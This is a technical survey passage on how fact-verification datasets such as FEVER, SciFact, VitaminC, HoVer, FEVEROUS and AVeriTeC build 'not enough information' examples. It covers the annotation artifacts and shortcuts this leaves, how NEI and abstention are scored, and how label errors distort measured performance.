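# Annotation artifacts in insufficient-evidence labels and what abstention training learns

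## What the insufficient-evidence label means and what a shortcut is

In fact verification, a program receives a short claim and some text, and decides whether the text supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. Researchers usually label the third verdict NEI, for "not enough information". The best-known version of the task comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences and then checked against Wikipedia.

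NEI examples are awkward to make because an annotator can point to a sentence that supports a claim, but not to one that shows information is missing. The dataset's builders have to pair the claim with some passage, or with none, and that choice can leave regularities in the text. A model may then learn these regularities instead of learning to judge evidence.

### A claim, an evidence set and a label

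An example is a triple (c, E, y), where c is the claim, E = {e₁, …, eₖ} is the evidence set and y is support, refute or NEI. A verifier is a model that takes c and E and outputs y. The evidence is sufficient if E settles c without outside knowledge, and y should be NEI exactly when E is insufficient. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) conclude in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that NEI is a property of the pair (c, E), so the label can change when E changes, even if c stays the same. The support and refute labels also depend on E, but a passage rarely refutes a true claim, so treating these labels as facts about the claim is less harmful.

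FEVER's guidelines follow this reading by having annotators ask what they would believe if "given only the selected sentences". For the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer, Thorne and colleagues recommended NEI, although most people would say the sentence refutes the claim. Their reasons were that a person can hold two citizenships and that the annotator's own knowledge should not count.

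The same guidelines also reserve NEI for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute, so E is all of Wikipedia. A verifier is given only a few sentences, and a label that is right for all of Wikipedia can be wrong for those sentences. If they are picked at random, nearly every claim is NEI, including those that FEVER labels as supported.

Sufficiency is also different from truth. For question answering, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. The definition needs no reference answer, and a context can be sufficient even if the answer it contains is false. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question "Which country does Ali live in?" because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

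### One claim under four evidence conditions

FEVER contains the claim "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." Verifying this claim requires two sentences from two Wikipedia pages. The table pairs the claim with four evidence sets.

| Evidence set | Correct label | What it takes to get the label right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The riots occurred in Los Angeles County; Los Angeles County is the most populous in the USA | Support | Joining two facts |
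| An empty field, or a fixed "no evidence" string | NEI | Detecting that there is no passage |
| "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island." | NEI | Detecting that the passage is about something else |
| The riots occurred in Los Angeles County | NEI | Working out what the claim requires and finding one part missing |

Three rows have the label NEI, but their evidence is very different. The rule "answer NEI if the field is empty" is always right on placeholder evidence, as in the second row, but doesn't help with the other two. "Answer NEI if claim and passage share few words" also covers the passage about Kauai. It fails on the last row, where the passage names the riots and a county, and the overlap favours support. World knowledge also favours support, because the claim is true and many readers know it. Evidence like this is called hard insufficient evidence because it is about the claim's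 subject but doesn't settle the claim. A verifier that actually compared the claim's requirements with the passage would get all three NEI rows right, but we can infer almost nothing about the last row from success on an empty field.

Even careful people don't always agree on how much a reader may infer from the evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 300 real-world claims with prepared evidence. One claim named two men whom a court had jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage reported the act and the sentence but not the names. The reference label was support. A model with 9 billion parameters gave the same label and described the missing names as a minor gap, while a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family answered NEI because the names were missing. The larger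 model's answer follows the more literal reading, but it counts as an error. Part of any NEI error rate comes from disagreements of this kind.

### False, insufficient, unknown, unsure

NEI is easy to confuse with the claim being false, the model lacking the relevant knowledge, or the model having low confidence.

Whether a claim is false depends on the world, not on the passage paired with it. The claim about the riots is true, yet one of the sentences above fails to establish it, and a false claim can also be paired with a passage that doesn't address it. *LLMpedia*, a project that checks encyclopedia text written by language models, needed an explicit rule to separate false claims from claims with insufficient evidence. According to *LLMpedia* (2026), a judge without the rule treats "the evidence does not mention X" as "the evidence refutes X", which inflates the count of false claims.

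Knowledge is what the model has stored from training. It differs from sufficiency because a model may lack a fact that the passage supplies or have stored one that the passage omits. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of the time correctly answered 35–62% of questions whose context was insufficient, partly from memory and partly because some questions allow a lucky guess. Pavlíček and colleagues removed each claim's own evidence, leaving only passages written for other claims. The 9B model still returned a decided verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and 27 of those verdicts matched the reference label. The 27B model returned 21 decided verdicts, of which 17 matched. Some of the leftover passages may have borne on the claims, so memory need not explain all the matches, but in this task a verdict from memory is a mistake even when it is true.

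Some research on abstention gives the model no evidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains models to decline trivia questions that they cannot answer from memory, so the only thing to detect is a gap in the model's knowledge.

Confidence is the model's estimate that its output is correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Google's Gemma 27B, with no threshold in its instructions, becomes more likely to decline than to answer once its confidence drops below about 38.6%. Low confidence can have many causes, and insufficient evidence need not produce it. A good verifier should assign the NEI label with very high confidence when the evidence field is empty. Its confidence may be low even when the evidence is sufficient, for example if two sentences settle the claim but are so convoluted that the verifier assigns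 similar probabilities to support and refute.

The word "abstention" covers several of these cases. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as refusing to answer a query, and uses separate functions for whether the query is answerable and how confident the model is in its response. It adds a third function for conflicts with human values, which is a separate issue from evidence. A reader can't tell from a bare "I don't know" which function produced it.

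### Predicting NEI and declining to predict

A system can decline to give a verdict by using a label or a threshold. With a label, "not enough information" (NEI) is an ordinary class. The verifier trains on examples labelled NEI and outputs NEI whenever it scores higher than both support and refute.

The threshold version comes from the "reject option", which *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces to work by Chow in 1957. It needs no NEI examples. A classifier F makes a prediction, a function conf(c, E) scores it, and the system releases the prediction only if conf(c, E) ≥ τ. Raising τ lowers coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer. If correct predictions tend to score higher than wrong ones, it also lowers selective risk, the error rate among those answers.

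A system can both label a claim NEI (not enough information) and abstain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) splits a scientific claim into conditions and scores how strongly the evidence entails and contradicts each one. The output is refute if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, support if it supports them all, and NEI otherwise. The system then applies a confidence threshold to all three outputs, so it can withhold an NEI verdict too. The choice of confidence score partly merges the NEI label with abstention. The score is the largest gap between entailment and contradiction over the critical conditions. An off-topic passage should score near zero on both, so the gap should also be near zero, and the system will tend to withhold NEI where NEI is most obviously right.

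A rule can also produce the insufficient-evidence label. *MiniVer-V* (2026) describes a system for short videos that searches for evidence until it reaches a sufficiency threshold and outputs "insufficient" if the candidates run out, so the label does not have to be trained. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates NEI verdicts that come from the judging model from those that a validation rule imposes by overriding the model.

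A trained NEI class can learn whatever its examples have in common, including unintended annotation artifacts. A confidence threshold avoids that risk but depends on how well confidence tracks error. Joren and colleagues combined a sufficiency rating with the model's confidence and got more accurate answers at most coverage levels than with confidence alone. For one model, the gain was over 10% in the best region on the question set HotpotQA, but there was no gain on another set, Musique. The improvement where it occurred suggests that sufficiency and confidence are different quantities, since combining them should not have helped otherwise.

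### Artifacts and shortcuts

An annotation artifact is a pattern that the process of creating a dataset leaves in the data and that predicts the label without the intended reasoning. The term comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018). Natural language inference is a task closely related to fact verification, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For SNLI, the large Stanford dataset, crowd workers saw an image caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the captions, it should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which scores 34.3%, but it scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on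 the two test sets, where guessing the most common label scores about 35%.

The cues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, they added "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write an entailed sentence, they replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses, the closest equivalent to NEI, were longer and often added a purpose, as did the example in the workers' instructions, in which some puppies were running "to catch a stick".

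In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and beat the majority guess on six. On one dataset, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that saw both sentences (80.6%). They also measured how strongly single words predict the label, using p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w), the share of a word's occurrences that carry label l. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on data that language models generated, so the problem is not limited to data from crowd workers.

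A shortcut is a decision rule in a model that uses an artifact in the data and fails where the artifact is absent. A high hypothesis-only score proves that a shortcut is available, but it takes a further test to learn whether a model given both inputs relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. The strongest full model they tried scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Some of that drop may reflect examples that are difficult for reasons unrelated to artifacts. The model probably used both artifacts and reasoning, because 72.7% is far too high for a model that ignores the premise.

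Fact verification has the same problem on the claim side. The matching test is a claim-only classifier, which learns to predict the label without the evidence. Fact-verification datasets can also have shortcuts in the evidence. SNLI mostly avoids these because each caption received one hypothesis per label, so a caption alone reveals almost nothing about the label. In fact verification, the evidence for NEI examples often comes from a different procedure than the evidence for other examples. That procedure, whether it supplies a placeholder, a random passage or a near miss, is the example's construction family, and the evidence text may reveal it.

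### Scores for the NEI class

Precision is the share of a verifier's NEI verdicts that are correct. Recall is the share of true NEI examples that it labels NEI. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). The false support rate is the share of all true NEI examples that the verifier labels supported, and the false refute rate is the share that it labels refuted.

Suppose a test set has 100 examples, 30 of them NEI. The verifier labels 18 of the 30 as NEI, 9 as support and 3 as refute. It also labels 6 of the other 70 as NEI. Precision is 18/24 = 0.75, recall is 18/30 = 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. The false support rate is 9/30 = 0.30 and the false refute rate is 3/30 = 0.10. These two rates and recall sum to 1. Abdaljalil and colleagues treat false support as the worst error, false refutation as less serious and abstention as carrying no penalty, reasoning that endorsing an ineffective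 treatment usually does more harm than withholding judgement.

Recall alone favors verifiers that rarely decide a claim, since one that always answers NEI has a recall of 1. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the 27B model found 38 of the 45 NEI claims but answered NEI 151 times, for a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.39. The 9B model found 33 and answered NEI only 93 times, which gave it a higher F1 of 0.48. They conclude that their models mostly varied in how often they decided a claim, rather than separating sufficient from insufficient evidence.

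The "abstention recall" that Wen and colleagues list for language models includes in its denominator the answerable questions that a model got wrong, on the view that the model should have declined those too. This measure mixes insufficient evidence with the model's own failures, so it is not comparable with NEI recall.

### Two explanations of a good score

A verifier that does well on NEI by all these measures may have learned to judge sufficiency by comparing what the claim requires with what the passages provide. Or it may have learned traces of how the examples were constructed, such as an empty field, a change of topic or a turn of phrase in the claim. Testing it on a set built in the same way as the training set cannot show which it learned, because either would produce a high score.

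Changing how the insufficient-evidence (NEI) examples are constructed can show whether a verifier has learned to judge sufficiency or to recognize traces of the construction. If it has learned sufficiency, its recall should hold up when a near miss replaces the placeholder, and its verdict should change to NEI when the one sentence that settled the claim is deleted. If it has learned traces, recall should fall and false support should rise, even though the label's definition hasn't changed. A model can also learn some of both, so it is useful to measure how much of its score remains after the change.

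## How datasets produce insufficient-evidence examples

In some fact-verification datasets, annotators search a large collection of text for evidence about a claim and label the claim "not enough information" (NEI) if they find none. In others, they start with a matching claim and passage and change one of the two until the passage no longer settles the claim. The procedure determines which claims get the NEI label and what text a verifier sees with them.

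### FEVER, from Wikipedia sentence to label

Thorne and colleagues built FEVER in two stages. In the first, each annotator received a random sentence from the introduction of one of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote claims that each stated a single fact about the page's subject. Annotators could not use their own knowledge, but they had a "dictionary" with the opening sentence of every page that the source sentence linked to. From a sentence about India's borders, one annotator wrote that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country. Verifying that claim requires the dictionary entry for China. Claims written from the source sentence alone would mostly have been paraphrases of it, and many claims written with unrestricted world knowledge would have been hard to check against Wikipedia.

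The annotators then altered, or "mutated", their claims in six ways. The guidelines illustrate these with the claim that Barack Obama toured the UK. The last column below shows whether a sentence reporting that tour would support each altered claim, refute it, or do neither.

| Mutation | Altered claim | Effect of a sentence reporting the UK tour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrase | Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | Supports it |
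| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK | Refutes it |
| Substitute something similar | Obama visited France | Leaves it open |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | Leaves it open |
| Make more specific | Obama made a state visit to London | Leaves it open |
| Make more general | Obama visited a country in the EU | Supports it, given that the UK was a member |

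Annotators could use their own knowledge when mutating claims, as long as some public information could verify the result. A mutated claim can therefore contain information that is not on its source page or anywhere else in Wikipedia.

In the second stage, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim. They saw the introduction of the page about the claim's main subject and the introductions of the pages it linked to, and they could add any other Wikipedia page. Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two to three minutes on a claim. Annotators recorded the sentences that justified a support or refute verdict, but recorded no sentences for NEI.

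The "not enough information" (NEI) label was meant for claims too general or too specific for Wikipedia to settle, but under the working instructions, annotators who reached the end of the page without finding evidence were to skip the claim and choose NEI. In practice, the label means that one person searched for a few minutes and found nothing. Annotators had a different button for claims that no public source could settle, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered.", and Thorne and colleagues removed the 6.63% of claims that annotators flagged as vague or ambiguous. The remaining NEI claims are mostly ones that someone could check somewhere, though apparently not in Wikipedia.

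About a quarter of FEVER's training claims (35,639 of 145,449) have the NEI label, and none of them comes with evidence. Anyone who trains a verifier on them has to supply a passage, as Thorne and colleagues did by sampling sentences from Wikipedia.

### Why FEVER's label partly belongs to the claim

FEVER's annotators judged every claim against the same evidence, all of Wikipedia, so any variation in the label has to come from the claim. The label therefore partly reflects whether the claim is the kind of statement that Wikipedia can confirm or refute.

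The annotators agreed that a list of someone's films or jobs need not be complete, so an article that calls a man an actor can't refute the claim that he is a lawyer. They also agreed that evidence could refute "[Person] was in [film]" only if it showed that the person was born after the film came out or made their acting debut a few years later. But everyone has exactly one birthplace, so a sentence that gives a different town is enough to refute a claim about where someone was born.

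Suppose one false claim about an actor names the wrong film and another about the same actor names the wrong birthplace. Annotators following these rules will usually label the first NEI and the second refuted. A classifier can therefore almost rule out "refuted" from the words "was in" and a film title, without reading any evidence. This cue comes from annotators consistently applying sensible rules about what a passage can exclude, not from carelessness.

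Making claims more specific probably adds a second cue, an extra detail that Wikipedia often lacks. Added purposes marked neutral hypotheses in SNLI in much the same way.

The recommendation to label "Shakira is Canadian" as NEI follows the same reasoning, since one citizenship doesn't exclude another. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves, most of the faulty ones had a correct label but sentences that did not justify it. They responded by asking annotators to be cautious and require an explicit statement, such as a sentence saying that Shakira was denied Canadian citizenship. As a result, the NEI class includes claims that almost any reader would call false, and the builders of two later datasets decided that this was too great a drawback.

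### SciFact and the abstract that leaves the finding out

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presents SciFact, a set of 1,409 claims about biomedical research derived from citation sentences, in which one article describes what another found. Annotators read each citation sentence in context and wrote up to three claims from it without seeing the cited article's abstract. Other annotators then compared each claim with that abstract. They found evidence in 63% of the cited abstracts, and 516 claims were labeled "no info", which corresponds to NEI.

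Many of SciFact's NEI claims are probably true. If the citing authors described the cited article correctly, the full article supports the claim and the abstract leaves the finding out. The NEI label is correct only because E is limited to the abstract. Wadden and colleagues used abstracts partly because earlier attempts to annotate full documents had produced low agreement. This choice gave SciFact hard insufficient-evidence examples that nobody wrote to be insufficient, which are difficult to get in any other way.

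SciFact had few natural refutations because authors mostly cite work that agrees with their description of it. An expert in language processing therefore created refuted claims by negating existing ones, taking care to avoid giveaways like "not". Any remaining trace of this rewriting would help a verifier separate refute from the other two labels more than it would help identify NEI. Annotators marked the decisive sentences for support and refute but had none to mark for NEI. A system that passes only marked sentences to its verifier therefore has nothing to pass for NEI claims, which is the same gap as in FEVER on a smaller scale.

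The NEI label means different things in different scientific datasets. The survey *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023) observes that NEI in SciFact means that no candidate abstract contains suitable evidence, while in other datasets the evidence itself states or implies that current knowledge doesn't allow a conclusion. For example, a review article might say that the existing trials are too small to tell. Such a passage addresses the claim directly, and a verifier could identify it from stock phrases about the need for more research. *SciFact-Open* (2022), an extension of SciFact, instead assigns NEI to every abstract in the collection that neither supports nor refutes the claim. Most of these abstracts will have little to do with the claim, so the typical NEI example becomes very easy to classify.

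Combining datasets can add a cue that neither had alone. The benchmark in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) merges filtered SciFact claims with claims from CliniFact, a dataset about clinical research. All 1,025 of its NEI claims come from CliniFact and all 152 of its contradicted claims come from SciFact, while supported claims come from both. A system could ignore the evidence, answer "NEI" for every claim that sounds like CliniFact and answer "supported" for the rest. If it always recognized the source, it would get 1,321 of the 2,035 claims right (65%), with an NEI recall of 1. Always answering "NEI" would get 50% right.

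### Changing one side of the pair: VitaminC and HoVer

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) takes its evidence from Wikipedia edits. Annotators looked at 304,671 edited sentences and kept the 107,056 in which a fact had changed. For each of these, they tried to write one claim that the old sentence supports and the new sentence refutes, and a second claim with the roles swapped. Some edits only add or delete a fact, so the two versions don't contradict each other. For these, annotators wrote a single claim, and the version without the fact became NEI evidence.

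One NEI example in VitaminC pairs the claim "John Stones won both the Premier League and EFL Cup in 2018" with a sentence that mentions only the Premier League. The sentence is about the right player and year and confirms half of the claim, so neither a change of topic nor low word overlap reveals the label. Of the 325,724 pairs that came from real edits, 69,291 (about 21%) are NEI. Each of those claims also appears with a sentence that supports it, so a model can't label both pairs correctly from the claim alone.

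The design still allows some cues. A claim from a real edit is paired with one sentence that supports it and another that either refutes it or is neutral. Because no such claim has both a refuting and a neutral sentence, its wording could still hint at whether the refuting label or the NEI label is possible. The neutral sentence may also tend to be shorter than the supporting one, because it lacks a fact.

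A larger imbalance comes from the synthetic part of the dataset. Schuster and colleagues had annotators rewrite the evidence for FEVER claims to flip the verdict, which produced 163,180 pairs. These make up 33.4% of the whole dataset by the count in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026). None of them are NEI, so a verifier that recognizes a FEVER-style claim can rule out that label. The claims are also recognizable. In samples that Schuster and colleagues sorted by hand, 48% of the claims from real edits were about quantities, compared with 9% of the synthetic ones.

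*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) keeps the supporting sentences fixed and changes the claim. Workers first turned question-answer pairs into claims that require facts from two Wikipedia articles to verify. They extended some of these claims to three or four articles by replacing a name with a description, so that "Patrick Carpentier" became the Rookie of the Year in a particular racing season. Workers then altered claims by negating them or making them more specific or more general, and software swapped in other words and names. Evidence that was sufficient for the original claim might not be enough for the altered one.

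Five workers labelled each altered claim as supported, refuted or NEI, using only the supplied sentences. Jiang and colleagues found that refuted and NEI were too hard to tell apart. In one of their examples, the claim is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the supplied sentence describes the director of a 2010 film, Christopher Nolan, as English. "English" seems to contradict "American", but Bale could have made another film that year with an American director, so the correct label is NEI. When another annotator relabelled 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched the majority label. After Jiang and colleagues merged refuted and NEI into "not supported", 90% matched, and they released the dataset with two labels.

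The merge makes HoVer's labels more reliable, but a model can score well without distinguishing contradicted claims from those with insufficient evidence, which is the distinction that matters for abstention. Other work leaves out the insufficient-evidence label. According to Jiang and colleagues, the table-checking dataset TabFact omitted neutral claims because accurate labels were hard to collect. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* discards VitaminC's NEI pairs to fit a true-or-false format.

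Claim length is also a cue in HoVer's training set, where 72% of claims that draw on two articles are supported, compared with 41% of claims that draw on four. Average length rises from 19.0 tokens for two-article claims to 31.6 for four-article claims, so a long claim is more likely to be labeled "not supported". In the development set, the supported shares are 46% and 49%, so a model that relied on length would gain little there.

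### Attaching evidence to a failed search: FEVEROUS and AVeriTeC

*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), from a group that included several of FEVER's builders, changed the procedure in two ways. Its 87,026 claims can be checked against sentences and tables from whole Wikipedia pages. Annotators still wrote the claims first and labelled them separately, but those who chose NEI now had to attach the most relevant information they had found. Aly and colleagues wanted every label to depend on evidence, so that none would be easier to predict than the others.

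Aly and colleagues also changed the standard for refuting a claim. Annotators asked themselves, "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" If the claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and the article describes her only as Colombian, the answer is yes, so the claim is labeled "refuted". Aly and colleagues thought an NEI label would be forced and unnatural here. They acknowledged that the new rule depends partly on what an annotator expects a Wikipedia page to mention.

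NEI became rare under these rules. It labels 4,242 claims, or 5% of the dataset, making up 3% of the training set but 19% of the test set. To get enough training examples, Aly and colleagues took claims whose evidence combined sentences with table cells and deleted a sentence or a whole table. The training data therefore contains two kinds of NEI examples, some with the best evidence a person could find and others with a complete set of evidence from which a piece was removed.

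Deleting a piece of evidence produces a correct NEI label only if that piece was necessary. If it was redundant, the remaining evidence still settles the claim and the new label is wrong. Aly and colleagues compared pairs of annotators and found that in 27% of claims, one person's evidence was a proper subset of the other's, which suggests that annotators sometimes included more than they needed.

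Aly and colleagues looked for artifacts while collecting the data, using a normalized measure of association that is 0 for unrelated events and 1 for events that always occur together. Evidence after the twentieth element of a page had an association of 0.09 with NEI, and evidence at the very top had an association of 0.14 with support. Both associations are weak, and they make sense because an annotator who finds no answer near the top keeps scrolling.

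*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that people actually made, collected from the articles of 50 fact-checking organizations. One annotator extracted the claim from the article. A second broke the fact-check into questions and answered them from web pages, with search results limited to pages from before the claim. A third, who had not seen the article, gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. The second and third annotators disagreed on about a quarter of the claims, and new annotators repeated both steps for those. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded claims on which the verdicts still differed. So for each NEI claim, a separate reader looked at the same evidence and also found it insufficient, which is close to what the label is supposed to mean.

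Schlichtkrull and colleagues call the label "not enough evidence". They also added a fourth label for claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, some of which might otherwise have ended up in the NEI class. Many fact-checking organizations call a claim false when nothing supports it, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues told annotators to label such claims "not enough evidence" unless the evidence made them very unlikely.

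To apply this rule, annotators must judge what a search should have found. One claim stated that a Covid-19 curfew was Kenya's first nationwide curfew since independence. The annotator found no earlier one, but records of one might not be online, so the guidelines recommend "not enough evidence". By contrast, annotators can refute a claim linking Shakira to Canada, because so much information about her is available that a connection would have turned up. The rule is reasonable, but it ties the label to how well documented the subject is. A verifier could learn to answer "refuted" for celebrities and "not enough evidence" for obscure subjects.

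AVeriTeC also records the fixed text "No answer could be found." as evidence for the roughly 4% of questions that annotators could not answer. If these questions are concentrated in the NEI class, as one would expect, a verifier could learn to predict NEI from that string.

The table compares the six datasets. The last column gives κ, a measure of agreement between annotators that corrects for chance. The values are only roughly comparable, because the teams used different versions of κ, and some gave annotators the evidence while others had them search for it.

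| Dataset | What makes the evidence insufficient | Evidence attached to NEI claims | Cues that could result | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | An annotator finds nothing in Wikipedia | None | The type of claim; whatever later fills the gap | 0.68 |
| SciFact | The cited abstract omits the finding | The cited abstract | No marked sentences | 0.75 |
| VitaminC | An edit added or removed a fact | The version without the fact | FEVER-style claims are never NEI; possibly sentence length | 0.71 |
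| HoVer | An altered claim goes beyond the original evidence | The original evidence, with NEI merged into "not supported" | Claim length in the training set | 0.63 |
| FEVEROUS | An annotator finds only part of what is needed, or the builders delete a piece | The most relevant sentences and cells | Position on the page; traces of deletion | 0.65 |
| AVeriTeC | A web search fails or covers only part of the claim | Questions and answers | A fixed "no answer" text; how well known the subject is | 0.62 |

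### How often a search misses the evidence

FEVER's κ of 0.68 comes from 7,506 claims, each labelled by five annotators. The formula is κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed agreement between pairs of annotators and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If these claims had the same mix of labels as the training set, Pₑ would be about 0.40 and P about 0.81, so two annotators would give different labels to about one claim in five.

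Thorne and colleagues also had expert annotators go over 1% of the data without a time limit and search all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The regular annotators had found 72.36% of the sentences that the experts found, and the experts agreed with 95.42% of the sentences that the regular annotators selected. So the regular annotators' mistakes were mostly omissions, the kind of mistake that produces false NEI labels.

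The 72.36% figure counts sentences, but an annotator needs only one complete set of evidence to label a claim correctly, so it does not mean that 28% of FEVER's NEI labels are false. Much of the shortfall comes from claims such as "Akshay Kumar is an actor.", for which an expert added 34 sentences, mostly film listings, even though one was enough to label the claim correctly.

In a simple model where each sufficient sentence has an independent chance q of being overlooked, an annotator misses all n of them with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.28, that is 28% for one sentence, 8% for two and 2% for three. This q is probably too high for short, obvious cases, but false NEI labels should still be concentrated among claims that Wikipedia settles in just one place. Such claims are common, as annotators recorded more than one suitable sentence for only 31.75% of claims.

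More direct checks suggest that wrong labels are rare overall. Thorne and colleagues examined 227 examples and found only 4 with an incorrect label. They also reviewed 961 predictions by their own system that had counted as wrong. In 210 of them, the system had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators had not recorded, but the annotators had applied the wrong label in only 13. These figures cover all three classes, so the rate for NEI alone could be higher.

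The FEVEROUS results suggest that annotators disagree mostly because they find different evidence, rather than because they interpret the same evidence differently. In a third of the cases where two annotators disagreed, one of them had chosen "not enough information" (NEI), even though NEI makes up only 5% of the dataset. Agreement on the verdict rose from 0.65 to 0.92 when both annotators had selected identical evidence.

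### Claims that careful readers interpret differently

HoVer is a counterexample, because its annotators all read the same sentences and still couldn't agree on whether claims were refuted or NEI. *AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė et al., 2024) studies this kind of disagreement on claims made from yes-or-no questions that people had asked. Annotators compared each claim with passages from a full Wikipedia page and could say that they were uncertain, or that a passage was relevant but didn't settle the claim.

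Glockner and colleagues put an example in the uncertain group if at least one annotator had marked it in either of these ways. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which like κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On whole passages, it was 0.815 in the certain group and 0.377 in the uncertain group. Part of that gap comes from the many irrelevant passages that everyone easily labelled neutral. Limiting the comparison to examples with at least five annotations removes most of these passages, and the values were then 0.553 and 0.206. Annotators could apparently tell which examples were ambiguous, so the disagreement isn't just due to carelessness.

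Annotators disagreed about the claim "You cannot have a skunk as a pet" when given a passage stating that it is legal to keep skunks in Britain. Five chose refuted, one chose supported and one chose neutral. The passage refutes the claim if it applies everywhere, but doesn't settle it if it applies to some unnamed place. Glockner and colleagues had 384 examples labeled with linguists' categories and found that agreement dropped most among examples with vague wording, underspecified claims like this one, or inferences that were only probable.

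Ambiguity is a bigger problem for NEI than these averages suggest, because it is concentrated in hard insufficient evidence. In the certain group, only 3.4% of examples had a neutral verdict even though annotators had marked a sentence as evidence. In the uncertain group, the figure is 37.2% if each example is forced into a single label. Annotators agree on NEI when a passage is irrelevant, but disagree when it bears on the claim without clearly settling it.

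Glockner and colleagues also estimated how often two neutral votes are misleading. Annotation stopped after two people if neither had found evidence. To see what more annotations might have changed, they repeatedly drew two annotations from examples that had at least five. Two neutral votes were misleading 0.9% of the time for passages that nobody had marked as relevant, and 20.9% of the time for relevant passages in the uncertain group. They excluded relevant passages with only two neutral votes from their experiments. In FEVER, a single annotator's failure to find evidence was usually enough for the NEI label.

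### Counter-evidence that nobody wrote

Annotators can also make the opposite mistake and label a claim as refuted when the evidence is insufficient. Datasets like FEVER mostly avoid this because annotators create false claims by altering a sentence from Wikipedia, so Wikipedia usually contains a sentence that contradicts the claim. For false claims made in the real world, there may be no such sentence.

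Schlichtkrull and colleagues summarize a 2022 study of this problem, also led by Max Glockner. One of its examples is the claim that Covid-19 vaccines may kill sharks. Hardly anyone would publish a document saying that they don't, so a fact-checker has to know why people believe the claim and investigate that reason. In this case, people believe it because making the vaccines supposedly requires a chemical extracted from sharks. The study found that many claims can't be refuted without knowing the claimant's reasons in this way. It also found that the labels in some datasets don't match the attached evidence, because they rest on things such as assumptions about the speaker.

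A verifier that receives only the claim and some general text about vaccines should answer NEI. If the dataset copied its label from the fact-checking article, that answer counts as an error. AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull et al.) reduces the problem by naming the claimant and having a separate annotator check the evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the claimant's reasons are included.

### When a correct verdict counts as an error

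Suppose a FEVER annotator missed the one sentence that supports a claim and labelled the claim NEI. If a retrieval system finds that sentence and the verifier correctly answers "support", the answer is still counted as a false support because it doesn't match the NEI label.

Let ε be the share of NEI examples whose evidence actually supports the claim. Let s be the verifier's false support rate on the correctly labelled examples, and t the share of mislabelled ones on which it correctly answers support. The measured false support rate is then

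(1 − ε)s + εt.

With ε = 0.05, a strong verifier with s = 0.02 and t = 0.95 has a measured error rate of 6.7%, while a weaker one with s = 0.04 and t = 0.50 has a rate of 6.3%. The weaker verifier makes twice as many real errors but scores slightly better because it more often overlooks evidence that the annotator also missed. As verifiers improve, label errors account for a larger share of their measured error.

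The harm from wrong labels also depends on the construction family. If a mislabelled claim is paired with an empty field, NEI is the correct answer for that pair, so the mistake has no effect. A random Wikipedia sentence will almost never be the missing evidence, but a passage retrieved for its similarity to the claim might well be. Wrong labels therefore do the most harm in hard insufficient-evidence examples, where annotators also disagree the most. When near misses replace placeholders, part of any drop in a verifier's NEI recall may come from wrong labels, and the only way to find out how much is to have people reread the pairs.

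## How much the claim alone reveals about the label

If labels depend on evidence, a classifier that never sees the evidence should do little better than guessing. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, illustrate this dependence with the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title". The claim was true until the tennis player won in July 2019, so an older Wikipedia page supports it and a newer one refutes it. But they found that FEVER's claims reveal much more about their labels than this example suggests. Most of the obvious cues indicate refuted claims. The cues for NEI claims are weaker and less stable, although a classifier that sees only the claim can still recognize about half of the NEI claims.

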